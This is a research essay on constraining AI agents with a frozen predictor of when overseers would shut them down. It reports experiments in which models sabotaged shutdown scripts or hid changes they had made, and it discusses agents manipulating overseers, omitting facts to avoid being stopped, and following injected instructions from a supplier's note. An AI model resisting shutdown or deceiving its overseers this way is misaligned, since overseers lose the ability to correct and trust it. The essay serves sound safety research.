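# Frozen, independently trained predictors of when overseers would shut an AI agent down, and whether the agent can exploit them

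## What is a shutdown baseline, and why take its estimation away from the agent?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. The people who deploy an agent normally keep the power to turn it off. The person or team with that power is the agent's overseer.

For most software the off switch raises no puzzle. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has no information about its off switch and no way to reach it, so whether it stops depends on its operators alone. A more capable agent might disable the switch, copy itself to another server, or talk its overseers out of using it, and then its own goals matter too. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the standard definition: the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to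 prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement is what makes it hard, since an agent that does nothing is easy to turn off. (Talk of what an agent "prefers" is shorthand for how it acts. It implies nothing about an inner life.)

### Three options and a theorem

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the case at the centre of Thornley's argument. An agent has a shutdown button, which the overseers press with probability $g$ if the agent leaves it alone. The probability falls to $f$ if the agent tries to prevent the pressing and rises to $h$ if it tries to press the button itself, so $f < g < h$. The agent's choice affects only the probability of shutdown, not what happens after the agent is shut down or avoids shutdown.

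Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which it keeps running will reliably choose to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers the outcome in which it shuts down will reliably choose to cause the press. This is because tampering with the button moves probability from the outcome the agent likes less to the one it likes more, and in this set-up the agent gives up nothing by doing so.

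Five of the conditions are close to ordinary consistency requirements. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available, and its preferences are transitive. It wants a higher chance of the outcomes it prefers, and does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It also thinks at least one step ahead. The remaining condition, that the agent cares only about what results and not about whether it has tampered with the button, is the contestable one.

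Thornley argues that a useful agent would usually have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. His example is an agent that can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If the agent can also rank any two outcomes, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. In the other thirty, it has a reason to interfere with the button, either to cause a press or to prevent one.

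Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes how widely it applies. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat what is in his mouth but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to continue until its overseers ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because the request is evidence that continuing would end badly or because the agent gives weight to their wishes. This seems a fair reply about requests that the overseers have already made. It helps less with an agent that acts earlier and withholds from its overseers the facts that would have prompted a request.

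### A limit stated in probabilities

The contestable condition suggests training the agent to dislike tampering as a remedy, but Thornley doubts that this can give real assurance. The aversion may be too narrow. An agent penalised in training for blocking a button may learn only not to block that button, and could still use decoy buttons, promises, misleading arguments or concealment. The aversion may also be too weak, holding throughout training but giving way in deployment when the agent sees a chance of an unusually large gain.

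A constraint on probabilities is an attempt to deal with both worries. Call any action by the agent interference if it makes shutdown less likely than it would otherwise have been; hiding information counts. The shutdown baseline, $b$, is the probability that the overseers would shut the agent down if it did not interfere. An action $a$ is then allowed only if

$$P(\text{shutdown} \mid a) \;\ge\; b - \varepsilon$$

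where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The test concerns an action's effect and ignores its method, so nobody has to list the decoys and promises in advance. It does require some description of what the agent would be doing instead of interfering, its reference behaviour, and an exact statement of the event whose probability $b$ is; both are harder to pin down than they look.

The tolerance is needed because almost anything an agent does slightly changes the odds of shutdown. Even competent work makes overseers less inclined to stop it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the same problem with absolute rules: driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a literal "do not kill" would forbid a robot from taking the car to fetch coffee. They regard "shut down when told"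 as much more tractable because the instruction is clear. A baseline loses some of that clarity because it concerns an instruction that nobody has given yet. The tolerance also has to cover the whole task. If the agent could lower the probability of shutdown by 0.01 at every step and then measure from the new level, thirty steps would take a baseline of 0.30 to zero.

The worry about weakness also calls for lexical priority, which means that the constraint comes before the task. The agent first discards the actions that fail the test and only then compares the rest by their value to the task, so no gain in the task, however large, can justify violating the constraint.

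Benavoli and colleagues show why a heavy penalty does not achieve the same end. Suppose compliance with a shutdown adds a fixed bonus to the agent's score. The bonus has to exceed the total score available from tasks, but if compliance is worth 100 and each finished task is worth 3, thirty-four tasks outweigh it. An infinite bonus fails too, because every permitted option then scores infinity and the agent cannot tell good work from bad. Scoring compliance and task performance separately, and ranking compliance first, avoids both problems. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly argues that the current practice of training on human or AI ratings combines every norm into a single learned score, with no guarantee that obedience to the off switch outweighs task performance when the two conflict. When the terms are instead learned separately and ranked, the paper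 proves a bound on the probability of a safety violation that holds even if the learned terms are somewhat wrong. But the bound depends on how wrong they are, so the accuracy of $b$ is the weak point of the constraint above.

### Who supplies the number

Let the true probabilities be $g = 0.30$ if the agent leaves the button alone and $f = 0.02$ if it stops anyone from pressing it, and let the tolerance be 0.01. With honest reference behaviour, the true baseline is $g$. The actions that the constraint permits depend on the estimate of this baseline.

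| Estimated baseline | Lowest chance of shutdown allowed | Leave alone (0.30) | Prevent (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | allowed | forbidden |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | allowed | forbidden |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | allowed | allowed |

An accurate estimate of 0.30 forbids prevention, and an estimate of 0.01 permits it. Lexical priority does not help in the bottom row, because the agent calculates that prevention is not a breach. A smaller underestimate permits smaller reductions in the chance of shutdown. At 0.15, the agent still may not block the button, but it may leave a worrying line out of its report if that lowers the chance of shutdown from 0.30 to 0.20. Overestimates also cause problems. At 0.50, even leaving the button alone fails the test, and the agent's only permitted move is to bring about its own shutdown.

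In Thornley's framework, all three probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. This is harmless in a theorem about what the agent will choose, but if the probabilities are used to limit the agent, then the agent sets its own limit. An agent that does better at its task by staying on, and that has any influence over its estimate, has a motive to make the estimate low. Thornley's work also suggests that it might accept losses to do so, since he shows that sufficiently patient agents will in some cases accept early losses in order to affect the shutdown button later.

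The bias can arise without any motive or plan to deceive. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its learned rule for choosing actions. Suppose that training rewards finished tasks and that a shutdown leaves the task unfinished. Over 1,000 runs with the probabilities above, a policy that leaves the button alone finishes about 700 tasks, and one that prevents the pressing finishes about 980. If some versions of the policy estimate the baseline lower than others by chance, any version whose estimate is 0.03 or less may prevent the pressing. That version collects about 40% more reward, so training reinforces it. The data do little to correct the error, because once the agent has blocked the button, nobody observes whether the overseers would have pressed it.

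The closest measured example comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise reward while keeping a separately counted cost under a limit. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared agents' learned estimates of future cost with true values averaged over 1,000 episodes. Under two established training methods, and in several environments, the estimates were consistently too low, so forbidden actions with high rewards looked safe. This happens because training steers an agent that exceeds its limit towards the action with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average. For example, if two actions each have a true cost of 0.30, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low, the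 smaller estimate averages 0.25.

That arithmetic does not carry over directly, because the baseline refers to fixed reference behaviour and is not a cost that the agent minimises. The wider lesson probably does: estimates used to decide what an agent may do can gradually become more permissive without anyone intending it. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this happened even though the environment kept providing the actual costs, whereas an agent that blocks its own shutdown gets no such feedback.

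### Do current models resist shutdown?

Some AI agents resist shutdown in some settings, and the rate depends heavily on how their instructions are worded. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction also said it took priority over all others. The Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI ran a similar test on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The model disabled the script in 39% of trials when it was only warned, and in 2.56% when it was told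 to allow the shutdown, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. In the broadest test, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work 63,000 times across seven models. Agents could check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on one dataset. In a smaller run with no signature to check, Qwen's rate on that dataset was 47.5%.

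Thorstad gives four reasons not to read much into the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. Nothing harmful was at stake, it was one study of one task, and the resistance that survived clear instructions came largely from a single model, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen, or why it was wanted. The newer results weaken the objection about a single study and support the point about wording, but the objection about stakes still holds.

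A more specific gap for a shutdown baseline is that Biyani and colleagues, as they acknowledge, test only what an agent does once a shutdown request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would score as fully compliant. Disabling a script is overt interference. The closest example of covert interference is another of Fangcun's observations, reported by Rzeczpospolita, that the DeepSeek model sometimes changed settings to get round a restriction and then restored them, so a check after the task might have found nothing.

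### A separate, frozen predictor

The proposal is to train a separate model, the shutdown predictor, to estimate the baseline so that the agent no longer supplies it. Developers freeze the predictor's parameters before they train or deploy the agent, so nothing the agent does can change them. In the example, a good predictor returns 0.30 whether or not the agent would benefit from an estimate of 0.01, and training the agent on finished tasks no longer lowers the estimate. The agent, or some other model, must still estimate the left-hand side of the constraint, which is the chance of shutdown given the action under consideration.

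A frozen predictor also makes errors, and freezing keeps them in place. In a missed stop, the predictor wrongly predicts that the overseers would let the agent continue. This is the dangerous error, because it lets interference through. A false alarm is the reverse, and its main harm is lost work. Scattered mistakes matter less than a blind spot, a kind of situation in which the predictor errs systematically. Blind spots are most likely under distribution shift, when the agent meets situations that differ from those the predictor learned from. An agent in training might find them by trial and error, without access to the predictor's parameters. A related and well-documented problem in machine learning is overoptimization, which means optimizing a policy to score well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, until the true objective stops improving or falls.

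No published system appears to do exactly what the proposal describes, which is to limit what an agent may do using a frozen forecast of overseers' decisions. The evidence for and against the proposal is indirect. It comes from systems that imitated human overseers to guard learning agents, from learned reward models, from automated checks on what agents may do, and from the theory of incentives. These results apply only to the extent that what was studied resembles the proposal.

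## What exactly should the predictor predict?

The shutdown baseline is a probability, so a definition has to state which event it concerns, what the predictor may take as known, and what it assumes about the agent's conduct. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a causal model that keeps these apart. Their "shutdown problem" is a chain of five variables:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

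$D_1$ is what the agent does before the overseers decide. $H$ is the overseers' request, where $H=0$ means "shut down". $D_2$ is the agent's response, $S=0$ means the agent and any agents it has created actually shut down, and $U$ is the value of the outcome to the overseers. The paper's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can interfere through $D_1$, by steering the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or through $D_2$, by opening a new chat window after the user has asked. A long task is a series of such problems, and in each one $D_1$ covers everything the agent has done so far.

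Write $x_t$ for the history up to step $t$, $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference behaviour and $T$ for a deadline. The target is then

$$b(x_t) = P\big(S=0 \text{ by } T \;\big|\; x_t,\ \mathrm{do}(\pi^{\text{ref}} \text{ from step } t)\big)$$

The event is shutdown ($S=0$) and not a request for shutdown ($H=0$), because an agent that ignored every request would not change the probability of a request. The two coincide if the reference behaviour includes obedience, which Carey and Everitt define as $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. The predictor can therefore forecast a human decision while the constraint still applies to shutdown. Developers should fix the deadline by the clock, because if an agent could end the period early by rushing, its overseers would have less time to stop it.

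The "do" marks an intervention that sets the agent's conduct regardless of what the agent would have chosen. This differs from observing the conduct. Suppose an agent reports fully only when nothing has gone wrong. Overseers will seldom stop it after a full report, but they would stop it more often if it also reported fully when something had gone wrong. The target is that higher rate. In Thorstad's single-button case, the reference behaviour is to leave the button alone, and $b$ is $g$.

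The left-hand side of the constraint needs the same care, because the effect of an action depends on what the agent does next. The natural choice is to let the reference behaviour follow the action as well:

$$q(x_t, a) = P\big(S=0 \text{ by } T \;\big|\; x_t,\ \mathrm{do}(a \text{ at } t, \text{ then } \pi^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Any gap between $b$ and $q$ is then due to $a$ alone. The constraint limits only reductions in the chance of shutdown, so an agent may raise that chance by reporting bad news. Thorstad likewise drops Thornley's ban on trying to cause a shutdown, because he does not assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

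### What would the agent otherwise be doing?

Researchers who study side effects have already tried several answers to this question. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalise an agent for differences between the actual world and a baseline world. If the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing from the start, the penalty causes offsetting. In one of their test environments, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as a difference from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

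A shutdown baseline can go wrong in the same way. Overseers may well shut down an idle agent because it looks broken. Suppose they would do so with probability 0.40, and an agent's good work has reduced its own probability of being shut down to 0.10. That agent fails the test unless it undoes the work or alarms somebody. The opposite error is more dangerous. Overseers may have no reason to worry about an idle agent, so the baseline stays near zero even after the real agent has done something they would want to stop.

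Starting the inaction from the latest step removes the incentive to offset, but it treats whatever the agent has already done as normal. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on the belt. At the next comparison the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. They fix this by projecting both branches forward, with the agent inactive in each, and comparing the projections. The deadline $T$ has a similar effect in the formula above. Deleting a log entry lowers the chance of shutdown over the whole remaining period. The formula captures this drop at the step where the deletion happens, and from the next step on, the entry is missing from both branches.

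Inaction can also be harmful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. An inactive agent also sends its overseers no reports, so if it alone knows that something has gone wrong, doing nothing amounts to concealing it.

Suppose an agent moving a customer database to a new server has deleted 200 records by mistake, and nobody else has noticed. If it finishes the job without mentioning the loss, the chance of shutdown is 0.08. The tolerance is 0.01. With invented but plausible baselines, the choice of reference behaviour determines whether the agent may keep quiet.

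| Reference behaviour | What the overseers would see | Baseline | Silence allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start | An idle agent, an intact database | 0.05 | yes |
| Inaction from now on | A stalled transfer, no mention of the loss | 0.07 | yes |
| Normal work with full reports | An account of the loss | 0.40 | no |

The bottom row corresponds to what *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a policy baseline. The paper deals with "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. An overseer's decision seems to fit that description. In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. An agent that scores its options as if the person's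 position were fixed takes the long way round and gets 1. The paper's most principled way to estimate how a delicate part of the world would have developed on its own is to simulate a trustworthy default policy. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is about to take.

Someone has to choose that default policy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses a recommender that picks items at random to approximate having no recommender. A random agent would be a poor choice here, because its overseers would stop it within minutes and the baseline probability of shutdown would be close to 1. The same paper warns that any list of safe outcomes is likely to be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless policies. That problem also applies here, because two honest agents may report in different detail and so have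 different chances of being stopped, and measuring both against a single baseline will penalise one of them.

The definition of interference also risks being circular, because interference means making shutdown less likely than the baseline, and the baseline assumes no interference. Developers therefore have to describe the baseline behaviour without referring to interference. For instance, they could specify that the agent works at an ordinary pace, leaves monitoring and controls alone, obeys requests, and reports every event on a written list. This gives up some of the constraint's appeal, which was that nobody had to list the agent's possible tricks, though a list of events to report should be much shorter than a list of ways to hide them.

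### Whose decision counts?

The predictor could forecast what overseers would actually do with the information they normally receive, what they would do if they were well informed, or what they ought to do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) examines similar options for AI systems in general. Actual choices can be observed by anyone. But, as Gabriel notes, they provide evidence only about situations people really face, and so provide little about emergencies. This limits their use here, because shutting down a dangerous agent is an emergency.

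Overseers' actual choices also depend on what the screen shows, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much. In its leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the violation.

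The experimenters divided 80 volunteers evenly among four interfaces. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, six harmless and six that violated the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The first interface showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but connected them in a statement of what the action would cause.

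| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 |
| Instructions and full log added | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 |

Across safe and unsafe requests, people refused 64 of 240 (27%) with the first interface and 108 of 240 (45%) with the last. A predictor trained on decisions made with the first interface would have learned a much lower refusal rate for the same scenarios. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from the added information. Rearranging that information lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval runs from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The analysis was exploratory, and refusing one request is a milder step than shutting an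 agent down. Half the requests were also unsafe, whereas real overseers see few violations and may approve out of habit. The interface therefore probably affects shutdown decisions too, but the size of the effect may differ.

Such gaps can arise even when overseers are careful, because someone who reasons perfectly from partial information may still decide differently than they would with full information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI assistant who see different parts of a situation. It proves that the assistant can have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

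It may then seem best to predict the decision that overseers ought to make. Carey and Everitt's notion of vigilance comes close to this. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, the expected value of letting the agent continue is lower than that of stopping it:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{information}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid \text{information}] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0$$

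The definition is hard to apply directly because it requires $U$, the human's true values. Developers who had $U$ could simply build an agent to maximise it, and requests would then be much less useful.

An agent can also make correct shutdown decisions without being under the user's control. Carey and Everitt describe a policy that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user says. This policy shuts down whenever it should, but it would still disobey if the user's wishes changed and they simply wanted it to obey. A predictor of ideal decisions would similarly risk replacing the overseers' authority with someone's theory of good judgement.

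That leaves informed decisions. Gabriel finds these awkward too, because nobody observes them directly and somebody has to derive them by correcting the choices people actually make. The reference behaviour largely solves this if it includes full reporting, because the informed decision is then what overseers do after a full report. Developers can stage that situation and record the result, though they still have to specify what a full report contains and how it is laid out. The results are unlikely to be ideal, since people approved 24% of the unsafe requests even with the best interface.

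### A history that the agent has already shaped

The formula takes the history as given, including anything the agent has already done to its overseers. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the human wants the agent shut down half the time and, without manipulation, asks for shutdown in exactly those cases. After manipulation, the human may fail to ask. Utility indifference, a well-known design, compensates an agent for the reward it loses in a shutdown. In this case, the resulting agent manipulates the human first and then obeys any request it receives, which leaves the human worse off on average than an immediate shutdown would. A baseline calculated after the manipulation would be low, so the agent would pass.

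One response is to ask what the overseers would do now if the agent had behaved well all along. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) distinguishes counterfactual reasoning, which concerns events that have already happened, from causal reasoning about the future. Developers can test a claim about the future by running the agent under the reference behaviour from this point on, but they can only reconstruct an alternative past. The reconstruction would also remove too much, because in a past where the database agent behaved perfectly, the 200 records still exist and the overseers have nothing to react to.

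It seems better to keep the real history and to require the reference behaviour to disclose anything the agent has withheld so far. The overseers then respond to the real damage with the facts in front of them. (The history should come from records that the agent cannot edit, or it could mislead the predictor through its inputs.)

This repair has a loophole of its own. Staying silent for one more minute and reporting after that hardly changes the chance of shutdown, so a test of single actions would pass each minute of an hour's silence. That is why the tolerance has to be a budget for the whole task, which in this notation means

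$$\sum_t \max\big(0,\; b(x_t) - q(x_t, a_t)\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Because $q$ equals the average value of the baseline at the next step, the gaps add up to the total change in the chance of shutdown. If the probabilities are accurate and the history includes everything the agent's choices depend on, the overall chance of shutdown cannot fall below $b(x_0) - \varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is the history at the start of the task.

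The budget does not cover anything before $x_0$. By then, an agent may have spent months winning its overseers' trust, or may have made itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do real damage. A well-informed overseer would then hesitate, so an accurate baseline would be low. Carey and Everitt address indispensability with a separate requirement called caution, under which shutting the agent down must never leave people worse off than a neutral outcome. A predictor of overseers' decisions cannot guarantee that this requirement is met.

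### Why past decisions do not give the target directly

The obvious training data are logs of overseers' past decisions. Suppose the logs cover 1,000 comparable episodes. In 500, the agent reported fully, and the overseers stopped it 100 times. In the other 500, it left out facts, and they stopped it 10 times. A model fitted to all the episodes estimates a shutdown rate of 11%, but the baseline without interference, taken from the episodes with full reports, is 20%.

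With a tolerance of one percentage point, the constraint now permits anything that keeps the chance of shutdown at 10% or more. An agent that keeps leaving out facts in half its episodes has an overall shutdown rate of 11%, so it passes. In a single episode, an omission that halves the chance from 20% to 10% also passes. The complete omissions in the logs, at 2%, would still fail, but that depends on how often the logged agent omitted facts. If it had done so in 950 of the 1,000 episodes, the pooled rate would be 2.9%, and complete omissions would pass too.

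A predictor that takes the agent's report as an input can be more accurate but work worse as a baseline. For example, it might correctly predict a 20% chance of shutdown after a full report and 2% after an incomplete one. Using 2% as the baseline would permit the agent to leave information out of its report, even though the omission is what lowered the chance of shutdown.

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same problem in QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers used data on people who were not taking statins at the outset, but did not account for some of them starting later. Because statins reduce the risk, the resulting estimate is lower than the risk of someone who never takes them, and a doctor who mistakes it for the untreated risk may prescribe too little. In a shutdown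 log, interference corresponds to the statins and shutdown to the heart attack or stroke. The pooled 11% is the risk of shutdown under whatever interference occurred, while the constraint requires the risk without interference.

*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) proposes *prediction under interventions*, in which developers state in advance which decision a model is meant to support and predict the outcome under each option. The paper criticizes three common shortcuts, each with a counterpart here. Ignoring treatment corresponds to the pooled 11%. Including treatment as a predictor corresponds to the model that reads the agent's reports. Restricting the data to untreated patients corresponds to keeping only the episodes with full reports.

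That last shortcut yields the right answer, 20%, only because the example assumes that the episodes are comparable. Suppose the agent left out facts mainly when things had gone badly, and that full reports in those 500 episodes would have led to 200 stops. The true baseline over all the episodes would be 30%, but the filtered data would still give 20%. Van Geloven and colleagues list the assumptions that a valid estimate needs. Exchangeability means that, once the model accounts for the recorded facts, episodes with and without omissions are alike in whatever else affects the decision. Consistency means that a "full report" in the data is the same thing as a full report in the target. Positivity means that full reports occur in every kind of situation the model has to cover. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) likewise explains that a model can predict outcomes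 without an intervention only if some cases in the data went without it. For example, if no agent has ever reported deleting its own backups, the logs cannot show how overseers would respond.

The medical comparison understates the problem in one respect. Clinics record prescriptions, but an agent's successful omission leaves no record, so developers may be unable to tell which episodes to correct. It is safer to create the data by choosing episodes at random, giving the overseers a full report whatever the agent says, and recording what they decide. The report would have to come from an independent record of events. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file came from without relying on the agent's account. In scripted tests it flagged 107 of 120 violations. Reports based on it would therefore still omit some violations, and the measured shutdown rate would probably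 be somewhat too low.

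## How well can people's decisions to stop an AI be predicted?

A predictor needs examples of people stopping agents, or at least making similar decisions, to learn a shutdown baseline. Most of the data below cover smaller decisions, such as taking over a web search or refusing a single command. The overseers are mostly ordinary users who could halt the agent they were using.

### When web users step in

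In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people and had each of them do 20 web tasks with an AI agent. Ten tasks came from a standard set, such as finding a round trip within a budget, and each person chose the other ten. The dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks. The agent was a browser extension running OpenAI's GPT-4o. It highlighted each click or entry before making it, and the user could let it go ahead, pause it or take over at any point. The extension logged every action and who took it, so the data show exactly when people intervened. They intervened when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, ignored a price limit or reached a captcha.

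Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four styles. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and traded control with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short corrections earlier in the task and then returned control. "Hands-off" users let the agent do nearly everything.

The task was to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene, given the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action. The training set had 1,247 steps and the test set had 251. Users intervened at 37 of the test steps. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

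| Predictor | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms (of 214) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predicts an intervention | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.26 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples, with reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.32 |

The best fine-tuned model, based on Google's Gemma 27B, was right at 85.3% of steps. Always predicting no intervention, without looking at the screen, would have scored the same, because users didn't intervene at 214 of the 251 steps. The model correctly predicted eight interventions, but its eight false alarms cancelled out that gain. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's accuracy by 61 percentage points, but only because the original version predicted an intervention at most steps, so much of what the model learned was that interventions are rare.

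F1 is a better measure here because it gives no credit for the uneventful steps. It combines precision $P$, the share of predicted interventions that really happened, with recall $R$, the share of real interventions that the model predicted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only if precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) are both high. For the fine-tuned model, $P = 8/16$ and $R = 8/37$, which gives 0.30. Predicting an intervention at every step already scores 0.26, so the improvement is small. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no fine-tuning, scored slightly higher, with far fewer misses and far more false alarms. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, but misses should count more for a shutdown predictor because they are more dangerous than false alarms.

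These results may understate how well such decisions can be predicted. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the training set probably contained fewer than 200 interventions. The test is also stricter than a baseline requires, because it counts a prediction one step early as an error, while the baseline depends only on whether a stop comes before the deadline.

In other ways, the test was too easy. Guo and colleagues split the data by task rather than by person, so a model could learn from other tasks by the same user it was tested on. They also left out the hands-off group, because its logs contained no interventions to predict. That is reasonable for building an agent that asks for help at the right moment, but people who never step in are an important case for a shutdown baseline, because their baseline is close to zero.

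### Rare stops

Shutdowns should be much rarer than corrections to a web search, and accuracy becomes less informative as the event becomes rarer. Suppose overseers would stop the agent in 10 of 10,000 episodes. A predictor that always predicts they will let the agent continue is 99.9% accurate. A more useful predictor, which catches nine of the ten stops and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other episodes, is only 99.0% accurate. Most of its warnings are also wrong, since overseers would stop the agent in only nine (8%) of the roughly 109 episodes it flags.

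That is less of a defect for the constraint, because the constraint uses a probability rather than a verdict, and 0.08 is the right probability for a flagged episode. A predictor is calibrated if its estimates match the actual frequencies. For example, overseers should stop the agent in 8% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.08.

Calibration alone is not enough either. A predictor that returns 0.001 for every episode is perfectly calibrated here, because the overall rate is 0.1%, but it gives that same probability to the ten episodes that overseers would have stopped. With a tolerance of 0.01, the constraint then permits anything in those ten episodes. A usable predictor has to give them higher probabilities than the rest, and those probabilities have to be accurate. Guo and colleagues scored yes-or-no answers, which test whether a predictor can tell the two kinds of episode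 apart but not whether its probabilities are accurate. Testing either property on real shutdowns would take a lot of labelling, because shutdowns are so rare.

### Familiar people and strangers

Predictions improve a good deal when the model has information about the person. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked roughly 200 people to imagine that they were training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, such as a passport scan or a list of favourite films, participants chose whether the assistant could always share it, could never share it, or had to ask next time. The predictor was a language model given a person's earlier answers and some recommendations based on people with similar answers.

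It predicted the remaining answers with 85.1% accuracy. This time it did better than always predicting approval, which would have scored 69% because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers were approvals. Without any of the person's earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting approval. Including the person's answers to one to four earlier requests raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

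However, Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers, which were fewer than half of the total. In the answers they dropped, people wanted to decide case by case, and those decisions are probably harder to predict. The questions were also hypothetical. Even on the answers they kept, the model approved 15% of the requests that people had refused. It was right only 49% of the time for one participant, whose choices varied widely from topic to topic.

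Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, used the same survey for a harder test, predicting the answers of 51 people who were not in the model's training data. They counted only "always share" as approval. Their model reached an AUC of 0.68, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen approved request above a randomly chosen unapproved one (guessing gives 0.5). Its F1 was 0.41. The same model scored 0.90 on simulated data, so the weaker results seem to be due more to the difficulty of predicting real people's answers than to the method.

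Developers who want to forecast a particular team's decisions therefore need data from that team. They should expect the forecast to get worse when the team's members change.

### Overseers who disagree

People disagree most about the highest-stakes decisions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, answers about account credentials and driving licence numbers were split almost evenly, while almost everybody agreed about sharing their music history.

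Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar pattern in decisions about actions. In one part of the experiment, 34 people without a software background approved or refused each action of an assistant during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 34, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. About a third approved each of the other five, which included permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages. People were also not entirely consistent with themselves, as what they had said they wanted before the task matched the later outcome about 75% of the time.

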